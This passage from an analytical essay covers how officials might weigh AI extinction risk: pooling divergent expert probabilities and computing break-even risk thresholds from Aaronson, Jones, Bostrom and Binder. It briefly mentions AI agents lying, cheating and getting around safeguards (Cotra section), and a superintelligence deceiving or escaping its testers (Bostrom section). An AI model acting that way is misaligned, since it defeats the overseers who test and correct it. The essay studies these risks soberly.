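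A decision to let development continue also depends on a view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but they also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would increase it. Their case is stronger against precise figures than against the modest claim that the risk is too large to ignore. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration accepted that claim, although their estimates were far below the concerned participants'.

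Officials could keep the probabilities but ask for more information with them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends two further questions: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it will not? Whatever neither body of evidence covers is ignorance. Lohn divides each person's view into three parts that add up to 1, and calculates the probability as the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence for and against it. The skeptics' and concerned participants' initial medians could then come from these two views:

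| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned participant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

In this example, both people see equally little evidence for catastrophe. The concerned participant's figure is 250 times higher only because that person sees much less evidence of safety. Lohn does not know whether the participants thought this way, because nobody asked them, and their arguments suggest that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe. The three parts are as subjective as the original probability. But an official could use them to judge whether a figure of 25% reflects a known danger or a lack of knowledge, and so whether research could be expected to change it.

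In *Science and speculation* (May 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra answers Narayanan and Kapoor with more sympathy than most people who share her fears do. She compares science with a court that excludes hearsay. Both ignore some good evidence so that people with different starting assumptions and interests can agree on what remains. This makes science slow. Scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus on how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth after Svante Arrhenius estimated it in 1896. Cotra still wants to keep the strict rules, because she expects that governments free to act on speculation would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write good AI safety laws.

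But she thinks that with AI, the same rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. METR found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers. When it tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design broke down because programmers left the study or changed the tasks they worked on to avoid working without AI.

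Cotra nevertheless believes that scientists could agree in time to justify serious technical standards. Ten or fifteen years ago, people could only speculate about whether companies would let AI agents act on the internet without supervision. Companies now do this, and researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. The skeptics of 2023, who distrusted theory, said they would take demonstrations of this kind seriously. But these examples bear more directly on whether AI systems will misbehave than on whether they could kill everyone, which is what many of the skeptics doubt. Cotra gives no probability that agreement will come soon enough.

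## Combining many estimates into one

Officials who must decide before the experts agree usually want a single figure to compare with the risk they would accept. A *pooling rule* is a formula that turns several people's probabilities into one. The common rules give similar answers when all the estimates lie between 20% and 60%, but if one person says one in a million and another says one in two, the choice of rule can determine whether a project looks acceptable.

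### Three rules and five estimates

Suppose five equally credible people put the chance that a project causes human extinction at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Some estimates in the 2022 tournament were this far apart.

The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

(0.0001% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) / 5 = 12.2%.

The *median* is the middle estimate when they stand in order, which here is 1%.

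To find the *geometric mean of odds*, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* people, and takes the *n*th root:

pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds).

The five people's odds are 1 to 999,999, 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The fifth root of their product is about 1 to 245, which is a probability of 0.41%.

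The mean is thirty times the geometric mean. With eight billion people alive, the mean implies about 980 million expected deaths, the median 80 million and the geometric mean 32 million. The median is exactly 1%, so someone who would accept a risk of at most 1% would be at their limit if they used the median, but would refuse the project if they used the mean and go ahead if they used the geometric mean.

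The formula uses odds because geometric means of plain probabilities do not generally add up to 100%. For the five people, the geometric mean is 0.35% for extinction and 85.05% for survival, which total almost 15 percentage points too little. Dividing each figure by their total gives 0.41% for extinction again. Statisticians call this *logarithmic pooling* with equal weights, because it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that logarithms are a natural scale because a piece of independent evidence adds the same amount to a person's log odds wherever they started. If everyone began from the same prior, the pooled figure is what someone with that prior would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

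### What one extreme answer does

The table shows how each result changes when one of the five people changes their estimate.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 0.41% |
| Lowest estimate falls to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Lowest estimate falls to zero | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |
| Highest estimate rises to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.63% |
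| Highest estimate rises to 100% | 22.2% | 1% | 100% |

The median stays the same throughout, so it is unaffected by a crank's estimate, but also by the estimate of someone who has learned something important. The mean hardly changes with differences among very low estimates. The geometric mean changes a lot, and a single zero makes it zero whatever the other four people believe. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the formula gives no result. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List 2014) therefore allows geometric pooling only among people who give every possibility a nonzero probability.

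*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies pooling to agents that might exist inside an AI system. It lists as a disadvantage of the mean that no single agent can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability. Such a veto would make sense if the person who gave zero had a proof. In a dispute about extinction, it would let one overconfident optimist set the whole group's estimate to zero.

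Zeros also cause a practical problem, because an analyst who wants a geometric mean must drop them or replace them with some small number. In the tournament, 6 of the 88 superforecasters answered zero about AI. Replacing those zeros with one in a trillion instead of one in a million divides the pooled odds by about 2.6, and the analyst has no good reason to prefer either number.

### Splitting outcomes and learning new facts

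Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) classified the many pooling rules that statisticians had proposed. Dietrich and List set out which consistency properties the main rules satisfy and which they violate. Two of these properties matter greatly when the estimates are of extinction risk.

With the mean, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people give that event, but with the geometric mean it can also depend on the probabilities they give other outcomes. Suppose Anna puts extinction at 10%, permanent disempowerment at 10% and neither at 80%, while Ben puts them at 10%, 80% and 10%. If an analyst asks only about extinction, both methods give 10%. But if the analyst pools all three outcomes with the geometric mean and rescales the results to add up to 100%, extinction rises to 15%, even though Anna and Ben both still put it at 10%.

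*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the mean, gives a similar example. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds for each event separately gives 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. Rescaling them to total 100% makes the figure for each event depend on whether the experts were also asked about the others. This could easily affect estimates of AI risk, because some surveys ask about extinction alone and others combine it with disempowerment.

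Dietrich and List report a theorem that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the mean, weighted or unweighted, has two properties together. The group's probability of an event depends only on each member's probability of that event, and when everybody agrees, the result is their shared opinion. They doubt that the first property is always desirable. It is odd, for instance, that a group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on each member's probability of that combination, and not on their probabilities of snow and of wind.

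The geometric mean keeps a different kind of consistency, which statisticians call *external Bayesianity*. If everyone learns the same fact and agrees on how strongly it counts, it makes no difference whether they update their estimates before or after pooling. Suppose a discovery multiplies everyone's odds of extinction by ten. The geometric mean rises from 0.41% to 3.9% in either order. With the mean, the order matters a lot:

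- If the five people update first, their estimates become 0.001%, 1%, 9.2%, 52.6% and 90.9%, and the mean is 30.7%.
- If they pool first, they get 12.2%, and updating that figure gives 58.2%.

Dietrich and List warn that someone could therefore influence the group's answer by controlling when the discovery becomes public. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), Genest proved that, under certain technical conditions, only logarithmic pooling avoids this problem.

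Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the discovery is also evidence about who was right. The person at 50% considered the discovery about 5.5 times as likely as the person at one in a million did, so the first person now deserves about 5.5 times as much weight. If the group adjusts all five weights this way, the weighted mean of the updated estimates is exactly 58.2%, and it no longer matters whether the group averages before or after updating. External Bayesianity with fixed weights is therefore desirable only if the group should learn nothing about its members from the evidence.

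### Evidence that people do not share

Any average can be wrong when people know different things. In Neyman's example, two experts forecast whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads, with every bias equally likely at the start. Each sees the coin land heads once and raises their forecast from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice. Both the mean and the geometric mean give 2/3 in either case.

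Forecasters try to correct for this by *extremizing*, which usually means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. They raise the pooled odds to a power *a* greater than 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^*a*.

Odds above 1 then grow, and odds below 1 shrink. Neyman reports that Ville Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts with *a* = 2, and cites an analysis by Jaime Sevilla as further evidence that extremizing helps.

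How much to extremize an average depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends extremizing heavily when forecasts come from very different sources, but only a little when the forecasters work closely together. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because each forecast already reflects most of what the team knows. The skeptics and concerned researchers who debated AI already knew most of each other's arguments and differed mainly in how they judged them, so there is little unshared evidence for extremizing to correct for.

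Extremizing, which pushes a combined estimate away from 50%, can push it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who have independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and together they should conclude 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and together they should conclude 50%. Extremizing therefore moves the estimate in the right direction only in the first case.

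*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* accordingly defines extremizing as a move away from the *base rate*, the probability before anyone adds specific evidence. It also describes cases where an average should become less extreme. In the example of the five people, with *a* = 2, the result depends almost entirely on the starting point:

| Assumed starting point | Extremized probability |
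|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0017% |
| 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.01% | 14% |

Nobody can count past human extinctions to find the right starting point, and the people who estimate AI risk do not share one. Anyone who extremizes these estimates therefore adds their own opinion about the starting point, and that opinion can change the answer more than the choice between the mean and the geometric mean does.

### Rival theories and scattered clues

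In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. The mean is right when the estimates come from alternative theories, only one of which applies. If each of the five people has a one-in-five chance of having the right theory, the chance of extinction is the sum of one fifth of each estimate, which is the mean, 12.2%.

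The strongest argument for using the mean in decisions about extinction concerns the theory behind the 50% estimate, which contributes 10 of the mean's 12.2 percentage points. Anyone who gives that theory a one-in-five chance of being right must put the overall risk at 10% or more to be consistent, however confident the other four people are. To accept the geometric mean of 0.41%, they would have to give the theory less than a 1% chance.

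The same point holds in a more ordinary case, where two mechanics inspect a car before a mountain drive. One puts the chance that the brakes fail at 50% and the other at one in a billion. The mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds is about 0.003%. A driver with no reason to trust one mechanic over the other should stay at home. If the second mechanic had first said "one in a million" and then changed it to "one in a billion", it would make no sense for the driver to set off because of that change.

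Supporters of the geometric mean answer that very low estimates often contain real knowledge. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has checked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. Each gives about 0.04% to the bed they checked and about 50% to each of the others. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, and the geometric mean gives that bed 94.6%, while the mean gives it only 50%. The experts have separate clues, and each one's low estimate comes from having checked that bed.

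A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* raised a similar objection. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate a tiny probability from its length, but the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

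A low estimate does not always reflect knowledge. In the essay's example of forecasting twenty coin flips, someone with no special knowledge gives any particular sequence of heads and tails a chance of about one in a million. Someone who gives one sequence a 10% chance is making a far more surprising claim, and presumably has a reason. Similarly, a skeptic's estimate of one in a million for extinction may reflect strong evidence of safety, or only a habit of giving unprecedented events a tiny probability.

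On real questions, the geometric mean of odds has done slightly better than the simple mean or the median. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On 847 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the simple mean scored 0.138, the median 0.134 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130. But these forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the results give little evidence about how to combine an estimate of one in a million with an estimate of one in two.

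The best pooling rule also depends on which errors matter. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* matches each way of scoring forecasts to a pooling rule. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and we compare pooling their estimates with copying one expert at random. Under the Brier score, the mean of 30% beats random copying by the largest guaranteed margin, 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, the best choice is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 25%. Both the logarithmic score and this geometric mean are sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%.

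The expected number of deaths from extinction is proportional to its probability, so an error of one percentage point changes that number by the same amount whether the true figure is 1% or 12%. The main dispute about AI is over how to interpret largely shared evidence, which makes it more like choosing between rival theories than combining separate clues. Both points favor using the mean to combine the two camps' estimates, though they don't settle how likely each camp is to be right.

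Even then, taking the mean too early in a calculation can mislead. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% a year under one theory and 0.1% a year under another, and the two theories are equally likely to be right. The mean risk for the first year is about 5%. Repeating that 5% for a century gives humanity a 0.6% chance of surviving. But the chance is almost zero under the first theory and about 90% under the second, so the true figure is about 45%. A fixed yearly average is wrong here because each year survived makes the more dangerous theory less credible. It is safer to work out the final result under each theory and then average.

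### Giving some people more weight

All these rules can give some people more weight than others. In a weighted mean, the pooled probability is *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1. Weighted logarithmic pooling does the same with log odds. If the person who estimates 50% gets a weight of 60% and the other four get 10% each, the mean becomes 31% and the geometric mean 6%. If the person who estimates one in a million gets the 60% instead, the mean becomes 6% and the geometric mean 0.006%. Moving the extra weight from the highest estimate to the lowest divides the mean by about five and the geometric mean by almost a thousand.

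Good weights improve ordinary forecasts. On the same Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight reduced the mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the gain from switching to the geometric mean. When the same experts answer many questions, an analyst can use the results to learn how much weight to give each one. But complicated weighting schemes often fit chance patterns in past data. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen 1989) reviewed the research and found that combining makes forecasts substantially more accurate, and that simple methods often work about as well as complex ones.

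There are no past results to show whose extinction forecasts deserve more weight, and the tournament's short-run scores gave little reason to prefer either experts or superforecasters. Equal weighting still requires choosing whether to count groups or people equally. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median forecast was 3% among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38% among its superforecasters. Weighting the two groups equally gives a mean of 1.7%. Weighting the medians by the number of people who answered, 29 experts and 88 superforecasters, gives 1.0%, but that figure depends on how many of each the organizers managed to recruit.

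Dietrich and List point out that a weighted mean must give each expert the same weight for every event, because otherwise the probabilities of all possible outcomes may not add up to 100%. An analyst therefore cannot use a weighted mean to give AI researchers more weight on the technology and political scientists more weight on how governments will respond. The analyst could instead pool each step of an argument separately and multiply the results, but the answer may then differ from one that all the experts agree on. Suppose one person gives two independent steps 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Both conclude that the risk is 9%, but averaging each step gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%.

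People's estimates may also overlap, as when a forecaster moves toward the experts' estimates before publishing a figure. In principle, an analyst can handle overlap, bias and skill together by treating each person's estimate as evidence and asking how likely that person would be to give it if extinction were coming, and how likely if it were not. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, showed that this method gives a weighted mean under some assumptions and a product of the experts' evidence under others. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found restrictive conditions under which it gives the geometric mean. But the analyst needs to know how each person's estimates relate to the truth, and nobody has been able to observe that for extinction.

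### Reporting the spread

Some fields try to get experts to agree before applying a formula. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of how clinical trials use expert opinion, describes a protocol in which a statistician guides the experts through a discussion until they settle on a shared view. Of the 14 publications on rare diseases, where data are scarce, 8 used this approach. Analysts who use a formula instead often prefer the mean, partly because logarithmic pooling can put most of the probability on values between the experts' views that none of them thought likely. Discussion has not yet produced a shared view of the risk from AI.

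Another option is to use a set or range of probabilities instead of a single number. Philosophers use the term *imprecise probability* for beliefs that are better described this way, and the survey *Opinion Pooling* treats it as an alternative to the usual rules. The five people's collective view would then be "between 0.0001% and 50%". This range shows how much they disagree, and it contains every weighted mean that anyone might propose. But it is so wide that a person with a risk tolerance of 1% cannot tell from it whether to go ahead. If they refuse whenever any estimate exceeds their limit, the most worried person decides for the group, and if they go ahead whenever any estimate falls below it, the least worried person does. A range also hides how many people hold each view, since it would be the same if four of the five were at 50%.

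A decision-maker can avoid most of these problems by asking for the individual estimates along with any pooled figure. For a large group, the number of experts and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles can replace the individual estimates. The report should include the pooling rule and how zeros were handled, so that readers who prefer another rule, or trust some experts more than others, can recalculate. The pooled figure still covers only the probability, and people may disagree as much about how large a risk they would accept.

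The spread of the estimates can affect the decision. Suppose five other people all put the risk at 12.2%, which is also the mean of the first group's estimates. If the choice is now or never, someone with a tolerance of 1% should refuse in both cases. If the project can wait, a delay to investigate may be very valuable with the first group, because their estimates range from far below the limit to far above it and finding out whose theory is right could change the decision. With the second group, finding out who is right would not change the decision, and the developers would have to make the project safer.

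## How much extinction risk would be worth taking

An official who has an estimate of the risk, pooled or not, still needs a limit to compare it with. The simplest way to find one is to calculate the probability of extinction at which a project's expected losses would equal its expected gains.

### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the benefit if the project succeeds and *L* the loss if it kills everyone, both compared with not going ahead. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the expected value of going ahead is

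(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is positive as long as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

In Häggström's example of the taxi at the lifting bridge, a passenger who expects to live another 40 years would lose those years in a crash and gain five minutes from a successful jump. Forty years contain about 4.2 million five-minute periods, so the jump is worth it only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 4.2 million. The driver's figure of 1% is about 42,000 times that limit.

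The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to loss. If the benefit is 1/99 of the loss, the threshold is 1%. If they are equal, it is 50%, and if the benefit is nine times the loss, it is 90%. The formula can therefore give almost any threshold, depending on what one counts as benefit and loss, and for whom.

### Aaronson's 2%

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his might be as high as 2%.

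By the formula, someone with this limit values the answers at 1/49 of what a catastrophe would destroy. For a person with 40 years left who thought only of their own life, that is about ten months. But a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Many of those people may care much less than Aaronson does about explaining consciousness or what came before the Big Bang, even if ten months may not seem much to give up for the answers.

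AI could also bring a larger benefit than knowledge. Häggström describes Aaronson as accepting the 2% risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That benefit requires a separate threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose that without AI, other dangers would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that AI would remove them all. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then accept an extinction risk from AI of up to 10%.

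Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had meant only the highest risk he would accept. But he also estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with "extreme caution". Because his estimate was about equal to his limit, a small increase in it would reverse the decision if knowledge were the only benefit. One commenter on the original post thought nobody could reasonably put the risk below 30%.

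### Thirty-five risks of 2%

Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for each competitor's models too. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 of them is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

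To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, developers would have to limit the risk of each to about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks from different releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all AI systems of a certain kind would turn on people, and a 98% chance that none would. The first release would reveal which is true, and the other 34 would add nothing to the total risk of 2%. Real releases probably fall between this case and full independence. They share many unknowns, but each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so a harmless predecessor is only limited evidence that the next model is safe.

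A defender of separate limits can reply that benefits accumulate too. A 2% risk breaks even if success makes life better by 1/49. Taking thirty-five such risks in a row would leave a 49% chance of a life about twice as good, which has about the same expected value as the life people started with, so the formula permits the series. But the series is roughly a coin toss between doubling everything people have and losing it all, which few would accept. And Aaronson's original benefit, learning the answers to the great questions, could not justify a second risk of 2%, because people can learn those answers only once.

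### Economic growth against extinction

The appeal of a doubling depends on how quickly extra benefits lose their value. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which presents an economist's model of the choice, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The life of a 40-year-old American is commonly valued at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

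Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption, because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, people should start using the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes worth more in comparison, so at some point they should stop. If the risk were 2% a year, the limit would be five years' consumption. Since a year of life is already worth six, they should never start.

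How soon they should stop depends on the *curvature of utility*, which is how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives. Economists often describe it with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a ceiling. If the risk is 1% a year and γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. Jones stresses that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

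His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start, and he uses it to find the highest risk worth taking. He compares fast growth with an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite. In half of the cases, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
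|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

These figures are break-even probabilities of the form *B*/(*B* + *L*). When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions put an average American's well-being at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would add 1 and extinction would take away 6, so the break-even probability is 1/7, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the break-even probability to 7.1%.

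Longer life raises the thresholds so much because, in this model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and accepts a γ of 2 should therefore refuse the gamble if AI offers only wealth, but take it if AI also doubles lifespans. Jones finds a γ of 1 or below unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. But economists estimate γ from choices about ordinary incomes, and those choices are weak evidence about how people would value 55 times as much.

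The model also implies that poor people should accept a higher risk of extinction than rich people for the same growth, provided they receive their share of it, because extra consumption benefits them more.

### Longer lives for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts longer life at the center of the calculation. Bostrom is a philosopher known for his warnings about extinction, but here he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures for aging and most illnesses. He considers only people who are already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. The benefit is then 1,360 years and the loss 40:

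1,360 / (1,360 + 40) = 97.1%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33.3%. The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. Discounting future years at 3% a year lowers the 97.1% threshold to about 44%.

These thresholds apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If developers can wait while research makes the system safer, they must decide how long to wait. About 2.5% of people die during each year of delay, but the survivors face a smaller risk at launch. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies a threshold that depends on how fast the risk falls. The waiting times in the table come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for discussion.

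| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The people and the benefit are the same in every row, but the highest risk worth taking falls from 97.1% to 1.0% because waiting becomes more useful. Calling 97% a tolerable risk assumes that delay would not make the system any safer.

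Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for some months or a few years, before deploying the system widely. His model assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so a system that researchers are still testing cannot kill anyone. That assumption is doubtful for a superintelligence that might deceive its testers or escape from them.

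The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that someone with 70 years left to live should wait until it is about 11%, while someone with five years left should launch at 65%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, and the old and the sick also have less time to wait.

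Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he counts each extra year as worth only slightly less than the one before. On this assumption, a doubled life is about 1.67 times as good, and a person should accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to get it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom offers a survey showing how much risk people would accept.

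The simplest version of Bostrom's model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people. A policy of killing 97% of humanity and giving the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42 and pass the test. Jones also treats the two as equal, and notes that many people would not. Bostrom does not recommend a policy on the basis of these models. He presents the interests of existing people as one part of a fuller moral view.

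### Counting future generations

Philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad for any reason beyond the suffering and early death of the people it kills. If there is no further reason, the loss is about eight billion lives cut short. Derek Parfit argued that the loss is far greater, because extinction would also prevent everything later generations might have experienced and achieved. He thought the difference between 99% of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying.

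Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each lived for 73 years, extinction would prevent 7.3 × 10¹⁷ years of life. Giving each of the eight billion people now alive another 1,360 years would add about 1.1 × 10¹³ years. On these figures, the highest extinction risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 1 in 67,000.

But this calculation counts the future lives that extinction would prevent and leaves out any benefit to future people from success. If success also gave each of them 1,400 years of life, and the same number were born, the now-or-never threshold would be about 95%. Jones's results also depend on whether success lengthens future lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the highest risk worth taking from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death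 rate halves. The increase is so large partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Without that effect, he finds that someone who counts all generations equally would still accept up to a 50% risk to double everyone's lifespan.

The possibility of waiting changes this result more than it changes Bostrom's. A ten-year delay would take away many living people's chance of a longer life, but later generations would lose almost nothing as long as humanity survives. The main reason to hurry for their sake is that something else might destroy humanity first. In the model in Binder (2021), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch is greater than the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe.

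Suppose that the risk of some other catastrophe is 0.1% a year, that AI would remove this risk, and that the risk from launching AI is now 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of 1.1%, which is eleven times the risk of waiting. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should therefore wait about 22 years, until the launch risk is down to 0.9%. But if they use Bostrom's basic model and count only people now alive, they should launch at once, because 10% is below the 18.6% they would accept.

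Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If safety research were slower or other dangers greater, the survival threshold in this example would rise to a few percent. Häggström sympathizes with arguments about future generations but now considers them an impractical detour, since the people alive today are reason enough for caution. He gives no limit of his own but says the present risk, which he puts well above 10%, is far too high.

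### Precaution when nobody trusts the probabilities

These thresholds are useless to someone who has no estimate of the risk to compare them with. The *precautionary principle* is meant for that situation. Its strong versions require people to avoid an action that might cause grave harm, even if nobody has shown that the harm is likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because inaction may also cause grave harm. Aaronson cites the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They feared meltdowns and radioactive waste, but in his view they left the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so worsened climate change. A ban on advanced AI could likewise leave people to die of diseases that the AI would have cured.

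The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he drew on John Rawls to defend the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under these conditions:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the worst outcome of the cautious option.
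- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

A particle collider that might destroy the Earth meets some of these conditions, but physicists could argue that a strangelet disaster was not a realistic possibility. Applying the last condition to AI still requires some agreement about likelihood. People have to agree that extinction is a realistic possibility, which is easier than agreeing on whether its probability is 1% or 25%.

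The condition about gains is harder to meet. The cases in Jones's table where AI brings only wealth and γ is 2 or 3 meet it, because people who already live comfortably would gain little, but the case of a person with five years to live who hopes for a cure does not. Sunstein's objection also applies if giving up AI would leave humanity exposed to some other realistic cause of extinction, because the worst outcomes of the two options would then be equally bad and Gardiner's rule would not favor either. The rule gives the clearest answer when people can postpone AI without much risk of another disaster, and when those who would die in the meantime could not expect AI to save them.

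### Choosing for people who are more cautious

A developer who accepts a 2% risk of extinction accepts it for billions of others, many of whom would refuse. Some philosophers think that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes, even if they agree on how likely and how good each outcome is. For example, a cautious person might treat a chance *q* of success as if it were *q*². This would lower a threshold of 2% to 1%, Jones's 7.1% to 3.6%, and Bostrom's 97.1% to 83%. Bostrom's threshold would remain high because the benefit is so large.

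*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* sets out two views on whose attitude to risk should count. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that when we choose for someone else, we should follow their attitude if we know it, and otherwise use the most cautious reasonable one. Richard Pettigrew would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give the more cautious ones extra weight. In his example, a lead hiker must decide in bad weather whether to continue to a summit with a fine view. The hiker cannot consult the others on the rope but knows a few would want to turn back. Most people think the hiker should descend.

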